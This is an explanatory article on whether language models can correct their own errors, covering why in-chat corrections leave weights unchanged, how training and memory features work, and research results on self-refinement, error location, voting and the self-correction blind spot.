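# Can a language model correct its own errors, and why does telling it that it is wrong not change its weights?

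## What happens inside a language model when you tell it that it is wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs text likely to follow it, one small piece at a time. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude give users an interface to such a network. Users correct them constantly, and an objection often produces a better answer right away. Research on self-correction measures how often a model's second answer improves on its first, and research on continual learning looks for ways to make an improvement last once a model is in use. Both have to deal with the fact that a conversation changes the text a model works from but normally doesn't change the model itself.

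A short exchange shows it. A user asks for 27 × 4 and the model outputs 98. The user replies, "that is wrong", and the model outputs 108, which is right. The next morning the user opens a new conversation, asks for 27 × 4 and gets 98 again. (A leading model of 2026 would hardly ever slip on so small a sum. It stands in here for some harder question on which the same thing happens.)

### The exchange, step by step

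Before the network computes anything, software splits the user's question into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of digits, and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. These tokens join the context, which is all the input the model has while answering: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own output up to that point.

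The network consists of weights, or parameters. These are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine how it turns input into output, and training has fixed them beforehand. A forward pass is one run of the computation, from the context through the weights to a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs another forward pass, until the answer is complete. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, write θ for the weights and give the probability of a text x of n tokens as a product:

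p_θ(x) = p_θ(x[1]) × p_θ(x[2] | x[1]) × … × p_θ(x[n] | x[1], …, x[n−1])

The upright bar means "given". Each factor depends on the tokens so far and on θ, and computing it leaves θ as it was.

When the user objects, the model receives a longer text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the programmer sends the full conversation again with every request. An option still in beta keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes between requests, which saves sending it twice, but it is still kept as text. According to the guide, programmers can also write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves. A programmer could put the 98 into the transcript of a model that never produced it, and the next forward pass would run in exactly the same way.

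The transcript may contain the model's wrong answer, 98, without the reasoning that produced it. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Opus and Sonnet models keep that reasoning in the context for later turns by default, but the interface removes it for older ones and for the small Haiku models.

One forward pass starts from the question alone. Another, with the same weights θ, starts from the question, the answer 98 and the words "that is wrong". Suppose (the figures are invented) that the question alone gives 98 a probability of 60% and 108 a probability of 30%. With the objection in the context, 98 might drop to 2% and 108 rise to 80%. Researchers call it in-context learning when the context changes a model's behaviour but not its weights, and some of them liken it to a weight update.

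The next morning's conversation contains the question but not the objection. The weights and the input are the same as before, so the probability of 98 is 60% again. The user might get 108 this time, but only by chance, because the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

A correction can also disappear within a single conversation. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens of context. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that when a chat approaches the limit, the application asks the model for a summary and replaces the conversation with it. The summary may drop details such as a remark about one multiplication.

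A forum essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares this condition to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no new memories. The essay attributes the model's condition to having "no pathway from context to weights". The analogy is good as long as readers understand that serving a model this way is a design choice, not an injury. It lets one fixed set of weights answer millions of people.

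### What training does instead

To get 108 out of a fresh conversation with no reminder in it, somebody has to change the weights, and that takes a different computation. It begins with a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a given example. For language models the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text:

L(θ) = −log p_θ(108 | 27 × 4 =)

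The loss is zero when the model gives 108 a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks towards zero. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), lists for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient update moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

or, in symbols, θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where the developer chooses the step size η.

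The arithmetic is easy to see in a toy model with only two weights, a score of 1 for the answer 98 and a score of 0 for the answer 108. The model turns scores into probabilities in the standard way, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total, which gives 108 a probability of 27%. The gradient is +0.73 for the score of 98 and −0.73 for the score of 108. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 0.93 and 0.07, and the probability of 108 rises to 30%. After about twenty such steps, the two answers have swapped probabilities. In a real model, 98 and 108 don't have their own weights. Their scores come from billions of weights that also compute the model's other answers, so a step that corrects one sum may also change other answers.

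An ordinary chat doesn't trigger this computation. The company runs only forward passes for its users. It trains the model at another time, on examples it has selected, which produces new weights to test and release. The user's message would also make a poor training example, because the loss above needs a target, in this case 108, and "that is wrong" doesn't include it.

Developers use the update rule at several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, and most of the facts it can recite come from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example outputs, such as good answers to questions. One example could pair the question 27 × 4 with the answer 108. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to reproduce those answers token by token.

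Reinforcement learning can train a model without a written answer to copy. The model generates its own attempts, a program, a person or another model scores each one with a reward, and the update makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. For example, a calculator could give a reward of 1 for 108 and 0 for 98. In the simplest version, the change to the weights is the step size times the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the attempt, so an attempt with a reward of zero doesn't change the weights. The calculator can reward 108 only if the model sometimes generates it.

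### Three things "learned" can mean

When someone says a model has learned that 27 × 4 is 108, they may mean that its answer changed in the current conversation. They may instead mean that the software saved a note about the correction and adds it to the context of later conversations. Or they may mean that the weights changed, so the model gives the right answer without a note or reminder. Many disagreements about whether chatbots learn result from this ambiguity.

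Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinctions in *Position*. They separate in-context learning from "in-weight learning" and divide an AI agent into a core model, a short-lived working memory for the current context, and a long-term memory from which the system retrieves material into the working memory. They point out that retrieved experience can improve later performance without changing the core model's parameters.

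The stored note comes from the memory features of current chat products. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory during a chat as a set of topics, which the user can open, edit or delete. An edit applies to every conversation from then on. The company's lesson on context says that the application inserts the note into the context before the user's first message. Anthropic calls this "written memory", to distinguish it from the "parametric memory" in the weights.

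ChatGPT's memory works on the same principle, but in a more complex way. According to OpenAI's 2026 product announcement *Dreaming*, the first version, in April 2024, saved memories during the conversation and needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process that composes memories from past chats, and the 2026 version builds on that process. The model still receives these memories as context. OpenAI writes in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", as a user's custom instructions are.

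Such a note probably wouldn't include the multiplication unless the user asked, since Anthropic says Claude remembers things like the user's role, projects, preferences and the people in their life. A note would also affect only one account. If another customer asks for 27 × 4, the model is as likely to get it wrong as it was before the correction. The same is true for the first customer after switching memory off, whereas a changed weight would still affect the answers in both cases.

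Saving a correction as a note does not force the model to follow it either. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming agent, Claude Code, writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index to them at the start of each session. Users can also write standing instructions in a separate file, and Anthropic advises them to add to it when "Claude makes the same mistake a second time". The model treats both the notes and the instructions as context, and Anthropic does not guarantee that it will follow them strictly.

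A chat can affect a model's weights in one indirect way, by becoming data for later training. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that for personal accounts the company may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. At best, a correction becomes a small part of the training data, and the user can't know whether it made any difference.

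### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

By saying "That is wrong", the user detected the error for the model but left the model to locate and repair it. Suppose the model had written out its steps: 20 × 4 = 80, then 7 × 4 = 18, then 80 + 18 = 98. Correcting this requires error detection (noticing that the solution is wrong somewhere), location (finding the faulty step, 7 × 4 = 18), and repair (producing a correct replacement, with 28 in the second step and 108 at the end). Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defines these as separate tasks so that an experimenter can score each by itself. In detection, the model gets a problem and a solution and judges whether the solution is correct. In location, it gets a wrong solution and names the first wrong step. In repair, it gets a wrong solution, with or without that step marked, and produces one that reaches the right answer.

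On hard problems, a model fails to fix most of its errors even when it gets help detecting them. In an experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that retried after being told only that its previous answer was incorrect fixed 16.9% of its errors. When a separate detector also marked the most suspect stretches of text, the model fixed 19.9%. The marks were approximate, so exact ones would probably have helped more.

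Locating the error is useful because it determines how much of the reasoning the software can keep. Samanta and colleagues had models write their reasoning as distinct steps and then identify the first wrong one. Their program discarded that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what remained. In the multiplication example, the program would keep 20 × 4 = 80 and have the model generate the rest again, which requires no ability that the model didn't need for its first attempt. On answers already known to be wrong, the procedure corrected 34% more of them than it did when the reasoning had no marked steps.

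Corrections also differ in where the verdict comes from. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises an answer using only its own judgement. External feedback is information about the answer from outside the model. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists sources of feedback that researchers have tried, including programs that run code, proof checkers, search engines, stronger models and people. It defines self-correction as refining responses during inference, that is, while a model is in use. The term therefore excludes updating the weights in response to the mistake, though a developer may have trained the model beforehand to revise well.

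An oracle label is feedback, based on the known right answer, that indicates whether a model's answer is correct. Some early experiments used these labels to decide when to stop revising. Revision ended as soon as the answer was right, so the model could fix wrong answers without any risk of changing right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask a model for it. Oracle labels are still useful in research because they remove the need for the model to detect its errors, which lets experimenters study only how well it locates and repairs them, as Samanta and colleagues did.

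By these definitions, the exchange about 27 × 4 was not intrinsic self-correction, because the user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the user was right. To test whether a model can correct itself without such feedback, an experimenter needs a carefully worded prompt that asks it to review its answer without revealing whether the answer is correct. One of the prompts that Huang and colleagues used begins, "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect."

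## Does a model's answer improve when it is asked to check it?

In early 2023, several research groups tried to improve language models' answers by having the models review their own drafts. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had the same model write an answer, write feedback on it, and then rewrite the answer with that feedback in its context, for up to four rounds. The prompts included examples of good feedback, which proposed a specific change to a specific phrase or line.

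Madaan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 revise their own drafts on seven tasks, and the revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average. The largest gain came in dialogue, where judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6% of cases and its first reply in 25.4%. In grade-school maths, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. Revision helped so little there because the feedback rarely identified an error. For 94% of the maths problems, ChatGPT's comment on its own solution was "everything looks good". When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the maths gain rose above five points. The researchers also examined 35 failed revisions of code and maths by hand and traced only 6% to the rewriting. In the rest, the feedback had pointed to the wrong place or proposed the wrong fix.

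### What was behind the early gains

Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied reasoning, using GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). They prompted the model to answer a question, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review, with up to two rounds of revision. They ran the procedure once using the known correct answers (oracle labels) to decide when to stop, and once without them. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

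| Model and test | First answer | Revised with oracle labels | No labels, one round | No labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

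Every score rose with the labels, and none rose without them. On a multiple-choice test, the labels protect right answers and also make guessing more effective. On a CommonSenseQA question, which has five options, someone who is told that an answer is wrong and then guesses blindly up to twice, without repeating an option, will find the right one half the time. For GPT-3.5, that would raise the score from 75.8% to 87.9% with no reasoning at all, which is most of the gain to the 89.7% it reached with the labels.

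Accuracy fell to 38.1% on the same test because the wrong options are often plausible, and a request to look for problems biases the model towards picking a different one. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt's wording. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K with the neutral prompt that allowed for either verdict, but only to 58.0% when the prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on Llama 2 and on GPT-4-Turbo, and all of them lowered accuracy.

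A poor first prompt can also make revision look good. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt didn't clearly state that the text had to include all of them, and the model got that information only from the feedback step. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the first prompt asking for all the concepts, and the first drafts of a later ChatGPT version covered 81.8%. Revising those drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

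Kamoi and colleagues then went through the wider literature with the same two suspicions. They found oracle labels in some of the best-known positive results and weak first prompts in others. For instance, some experiments on removing harmful content had never told the model to avoid it in the first draft. In their view, no major study up to mid-2024 had shown a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They allowed for three situations in which self-correction does work:

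- Checking is much easier than answering. Naming politicians born in New York is an example, because the model can check each name separately. So is the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 out of four given numbers.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, for instance from running the code.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback or revise, which in the supervised fine-tuning studies often took more than 100,000 examples.

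They also asked for a fairer test than comparing the second answer with the first. Both answers should start from the best available prompt, and the revised answer should be compared with answers from other methods that use the same amount of computation.

### When a second pass pays

Whether revision helps on balance depends on how often it fixes and breaks answers, and on how good the model was to begin with. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right on the first try, *f* the share of its wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of its right answers that revision breaks. Fixes add (1 − *a*)*f* to the accuracy and breakages subtract *ab*:

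change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ab

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 400 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It got 140 right at the first attempt, so *a* is 35%. Revision fixed 51 of the 260 wrong answers (*f* = 19.6%) and broke 53 of the 140 right ones (*b* = 37.9%). The model therefore gained 12.75 percentage points and lost 13.25, which left its accuracy at 34.5%. The net difference of two questions is noise, but revision changed whether the answer was correct on 104 questions, more than a quarter of the total.

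Revision raises accuracy only if *b*, the share of right answers the model breaks, is below *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is its initial accuracy and *f* is the share of errors it fixes. For a given *f*, this limit falls as *a* rises. If *a* is 35% and *f* is 20%, the limit is about 37%, so the model can break more than a third of its right answers without losing accuracy. If *a* is 95% and *f* is still 20%, the fixes add one percentage point (0.05 × 0.20). Breaking one right answer in 95 cancels that gain, so *b* has to stay below about 1.05%.

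*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a paper on financial questions, derives a decision rule from the same sum. It applies the rule to each fact that a complete answer must contain, but the rule also works for whole answers. A model should revise its answers if its error rate is at least *b*/(*f* + *b*). For Haiku on BBEH, this threshold is 65.9% and the error rate was 65%, so under this rule Haiku should not revise.

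On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always fixes it and changing a right one always breaks it, so a model with accuracy *a* that flips a random share *r* of its answers changes its accuracy by *r*(1 − 2*a*). At 80% accuracy, flipping a tenth of the answers at random lowers accuracy by six points. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 28 open-weight models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Revising every answer made 20 of the models less accurate. It also made 10 of 28 less accurate on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang then compared five wordings of the revision prompt on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered the average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers broke more answers than they fixed.

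In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, where the models had fewer right answers to begin with. Of the right answers that turned wrong, 69.6% did so because the model found a problem that wasn't there.

Large gains also deserve some suspicion. In Zhang's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. But in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured a first-try accuracy of about 82% for the same model on questions from the same set. Something about the first pass in Zhang's runs, perhaps the answer format or the length limit, must have lowered the model's accuracy, and the second pass recovered part of the loss. *The Calibration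 Floor* (2026) warns of this problem in small and mid-sized models. A grading program that can't read the first answer marks it wrong, then counts a second answer with the same content in the right format as a correction.

A developer could also have the model revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to choose those answers from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. With another model and task, revising every answer would have gained 27.6 points, but selective revision produced none of that gain. These results are exploratory because Zhang could not confirm for every run that the test questions were separate from those used to tune the classifier. Selecting answers is difficult because the classifier has to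 predict whether a revision will help, not just whether the answer is wrong, and a model that is unsure of an answer may get it wrong again.

### Answers that are easy to check

If breakages are the problem, revision should work best where a model can hardly mistake a right answer for a wrong one. Stav and colleagues tested this with five models and six benchmarks. The most extreme case was Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", and a solution sets every variable to true or false so that at least one part of each clause holds. Finding a solution can take a very long search, but checking one only requires going through the list clause by clause.

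The other benchmarks were BBEH, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level questions), and three word games: Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. For SAT and the games, the researchers prompted the model once to answer and again to check its answer and revise it if necessary. For BBEH and HLE, they had the model write a separate critique before revising, as Huang and colleagues had done. They never told the model whether its answer was right. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after revision.

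| | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

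(The Gemini Pro column mixes two models, because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through and the researchers ran HLE, Wordle and Hangman on Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

On SAT, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Haiku fixed 42 of its 57 wrong solutions and broke none of the right ones. No model lost more than 2.1 points on SAT by changing right answers to wrong ones, but such losses reached 13.25 points on other benchmarks. Most gains outside SAT were a few points. The main exception was DeepSeek's gain of 11.7 points on open BBEH questions. Pooled over the five models, the improvement from revision was statistically significant on every benchmark, but many of the individual gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

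On HLE, DeepSeek gained 6.5 points despite changing 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Scores between 10% and 20% are also about what guessing among five to ten options would give, so some of these revisions may have replaced one guess with another.

In the word games, most models improved a little. Haiku got worse at Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in 98.7% of turns, so it wasn't really checking them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

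Stav and colleagues then had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, rate each of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH on how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it takes. They compared these ratings with the average gain from revision. The rank correlation was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 would mean the same order. Movie recommendations, rated low on both, lost 4.3 points. The ratings still leave much of the variation in gains unexplained. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a fairly low verifiability rating, and a bracket-matching task with the highest verifiability rating gained only 3.1.

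The objection about first prompts applies to the SAT result. The revision prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one and correct any mistake. The first prompt explained when a clause counts as satisfied but didn't ask for this check. A model told to check each clause before giving its first answer might have got some of the same gain in one pass. A model's own checking is also least needed here, where it works best, because a few lines of code can check a SAT solution without error.

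### Bigger gains, at a price

Tie and colleagues are more optimistic. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, tests 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine helped on all six sets where they tried it, with gains of 1.1 points on CommonSenseQA, 5.3 on GSM8K and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Other methods did less well. RCI, from which Huang and colleagues took most of their prompts for maths and common sense, helped on three of seven sets. Without outside tools, Reflexion, in which the model writes down lessons from a failed attempt before it retries, lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six sets.

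The GPQA gain may be misleading. The average first-try accuracy was 18.6%, but GPQA questions normally come with four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. Unless the researchers left out the options, something went wrong in the first pass, and a second pass that only fixed that problem would look like a large improvement.

Tie and colleagues also published the two rates the formula needs for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its own answer and then answers them. On HotpotQA, the model fixed 52.1% of its wrong answers and broke 6.7% of its right ones. Because it was already right 88.3% of the time, the formula gives a gain of only 0.2 percentage points. On GPQA, where it started at 32.3%, it fixed 31.6% of its wrong answers and broke 8.1% of its right ones, a gain of almost 19 points.

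These methods take extra computation. On 150 competition maths problems, a direct answer took 791 tokens on average and was right 68.5% of the time, while Chain-of-Verification took 2,019 tokens and was right 75.0% of the time. Chaining several methods usually raised accuracy further but took even more computation. Models that already check themselves within a long chain of reasoning gained little from another check. However, Tie and colleagues compared the methods only with single answers, and 2,019 tokens is enough for about two and a half direct answers.

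### A second pass or a vote

The tokens used for checking could instead be used for voting, which researchers call self-consistency. The software has the model answer the same question several times from scratch, with some randomness, and keeps the most frequent answer, so the model never has to judge its own work. This works when right answers agree with each other and wrong ones vary. If each attempt is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 78% of the time.

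Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, a relative of self-correction in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers, with a plain vote over the same number of responses. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate with nine responses raised accuracy to 83.0%, but a plain vote over nine responses raised it to 88.2%.

Mirzaei (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counting every token each method generated, critiques included, and working out how accurate a vote would have been with the same number of tokens. The test covered three models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions from each of two maths sets. No method reliably beat voting. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, it did worse than the vote, although not every difference was statistically reliable. Even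 with the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. Ordinary Reflexion lets the model decide whether to retry, but the smallest model never retried because it judged all its answers correct.

To isolate how well the model judges answers, Mirzaei had it generate eight, then either let it pick the best or took the most common of the same eight. For the smallest model, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two maths sets. For the largest, it scored 2.0 and 1.3 points higher, differences too small to distinguish from chance. Models may therefore catch up with counting as they grow. The results showed no such trend for rewriting answers, at least up to the size of the largest model.

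Results for bigger models conflict. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that voting over separate attempts beat successive revisions on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It also found that "Please re-answer" worked better as a revision prompt than asking the model to find problems and fix them, which suggests that the critique made the revisions worse. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) found that, with equal computation, successive refinement beat independent attempts for the model families GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. But its method also votes over the successive answers and gives more weight to those where the model was more certain, which may explain part of its lead.

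The result also depends on what the model does in the second pass. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models restate the problem as a list of variables, constraints and steps, then solve it again with that list in the context. Across five reasoning tasks, one round of this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 30% to 54%, while one round of Self-Refine lowered it to 25%. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, went from 69% to 72% with the restatement and to 61% with Self-Refine. Wan and colleagues report that their method matched or beat voting when the number of votes equalled the number of rounds. That comparison favours their method, because each round takes two calls to the model and each vote takes one. Five rounds can take eleven calls, compared with five for voting.

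*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method that revises each of several answers and then takes a vote, and points out that revision can leave fewer of the individual answers right without making the vote less accurate. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first, all ten answers are right, and revision breaks three. On the second, four are right and six share the same error, and revision fixes two of the six. The number of right answers falls from 14 to 13, but the vote is now right on both questions instead of one, because right answers are now the majority on both.

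With training, combining self-correction with voting can take much less computation than voting alone. *PAG* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check and correct its solutions. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a vote over 8 solutions with one round of correction each was more accurate than a vote over 32 uncorrected ones. A model can also read several of its own candidate answers and write a new one. *Learning to Refine* (2025) compared this with a simple vote over the same candidates, and the gain over voting tended to be larger for models with at least 14 billion parameters.

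Voting can only return the answer the model already gives most often. In the invented example of 27 × 4, the wrong answer 98 was twice as likely as 108, so a larger vote would only make 98 more certain to win. Revision could in principle do better, if the model identified 98 as wrong. Voting also needs answers that a program can count, which rules out essays, emails and most conversation. The nearest substitute Madaan and colleagues tried was to compare one refined output from ChatGPT with four separate first drafts, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four.

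## Can a model tell that it has made a mistake?

Researchers disagree about how often a model can recognise that an answer such as 98 for 27 × 4 is wrong. On one view, a model that answers wrongly lacks the knowledge to answer, and judging the answer takes the same knowledge, so the weights that made 98 a likely answer will also make the model likely to judge it correct. On the other view, the model often has the knowledge but doesn't use it. It may have produced 98 without working through the steps, although with the same weights it could have worked out that 25 × 4 is 100 and that two more fours make 108.

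A model that lacks the knowledge to recognize its mistake has to get it from a tool, a person or further training on the subject. If it has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt or some training in the habit of checking might be enough. Each explanation can be true of some errors, so the important question is how many errors each one accounts for.

### Finding the wrong step

An early experiment seemed to show that models could repair mistakes but not find them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, all written by PaLM 2, a Google model. For four of the five kinds, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. Five language models then attempted the same task. The best, GPT-4, correctly identified the first wrong step,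 or the absence of one, in 52.9% of cases.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake, the researchers supplied the mistake's true location. Their software kept only the steps before it, as in the later experiments by Samanta and colleagues. PaLM 2 then generated the next step again with some randomness, up to eight times, until it differed from the original, and finished from there. As a control, the researchers repeated this from a randomly chosen step. The figures below are percentages for PaLM 2. The first column shows how often it found the first mistake itself when it judged each step in turn.

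| Puzzle | Mistake located | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 16.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 28.0 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 38.0 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 21.7 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Closing nested brackets | 14.4 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

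When given the true location of a mistake, PaLM 2 fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when given a random location. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the bottleneck. But many answers stayed wrong even with the true location, and the model also fixed some with a random one, so part of the gain came from having another try. A solution can also contain a wrong step and still end in the right answer, so giving the model the true location could lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

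Models raised more false alarms on solutions that had no mistake when they judged every step separately, especially when they reasoned about each step first. Tyen and colleagues suspect that this is because every extra judgement is another chance to report a mistake. For each of the five puzzles, they also trained a small classifier on the other four. It located mistakes better than the much larger, prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzles. But its best score was 37.7%, and their simulations suggested that repair needs a location accuracy of about 60% to 70% to be worthwhile.

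These models were from 2023. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could locate errors when given a correct solution in the context, and reported that they still struggled. This is some evidence against the view that failures of judgement come from missing knowledge, because a model given the correct solution only has to compare it with the one being checked.

A model can be better than another at recognising its errors without being better at fixing them. Li had three older models judge and then revise their own wrong solutions to school maths problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet fixed 29.1% of them when asked to verify and correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% and fixed 26.8%. Haiku presumably solved some problems afresh and got them right without identifying an error. GPT-3.5's detection rate does not by itself show that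 it can tell wrong solutions from right ones, because Li reports the rate only for wrong solutions, and a model that calls every solution wrong would score 100%.

Li also had the models identify the faulty step themselves and then revise with that hint. The share of errors that Haiku fixed fell from 29.1% to 12.8%, and GPT-3.5's share fell from 26.8% to 15.5%. DeepSeek's fixes rose from 5 to 8 out of 30 errors, but that sample is too small to mean much. Giving a model the true location of an error helps, as it did in the PaLM 2 experiment, but relying on its own guess can make it fix fewer errors.

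### The same error in the user's message

A model might overlook a mistake because it can't recognise it, or because nothing prompts it to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the software inserts "The answer is 3." into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The wording is the same, and only the position of the marker showing whose turn it is changes. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply must know enough arithmetic to recognise it.

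Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here means the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. On trivial questions, for example, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7% when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot on those questions is 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%. A blind spot of 100% would mean that the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, and 0% would mean that the error's position makes no difference.

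The main experiment tested 14 open-weight models not trained for long reasoning. It used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 solutions to harder maths problems in which another language model had made genuine mistakes. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
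|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

For the last column, Tsui added only the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well. So the weights must already have contained most of what the model needed to correct its errors.

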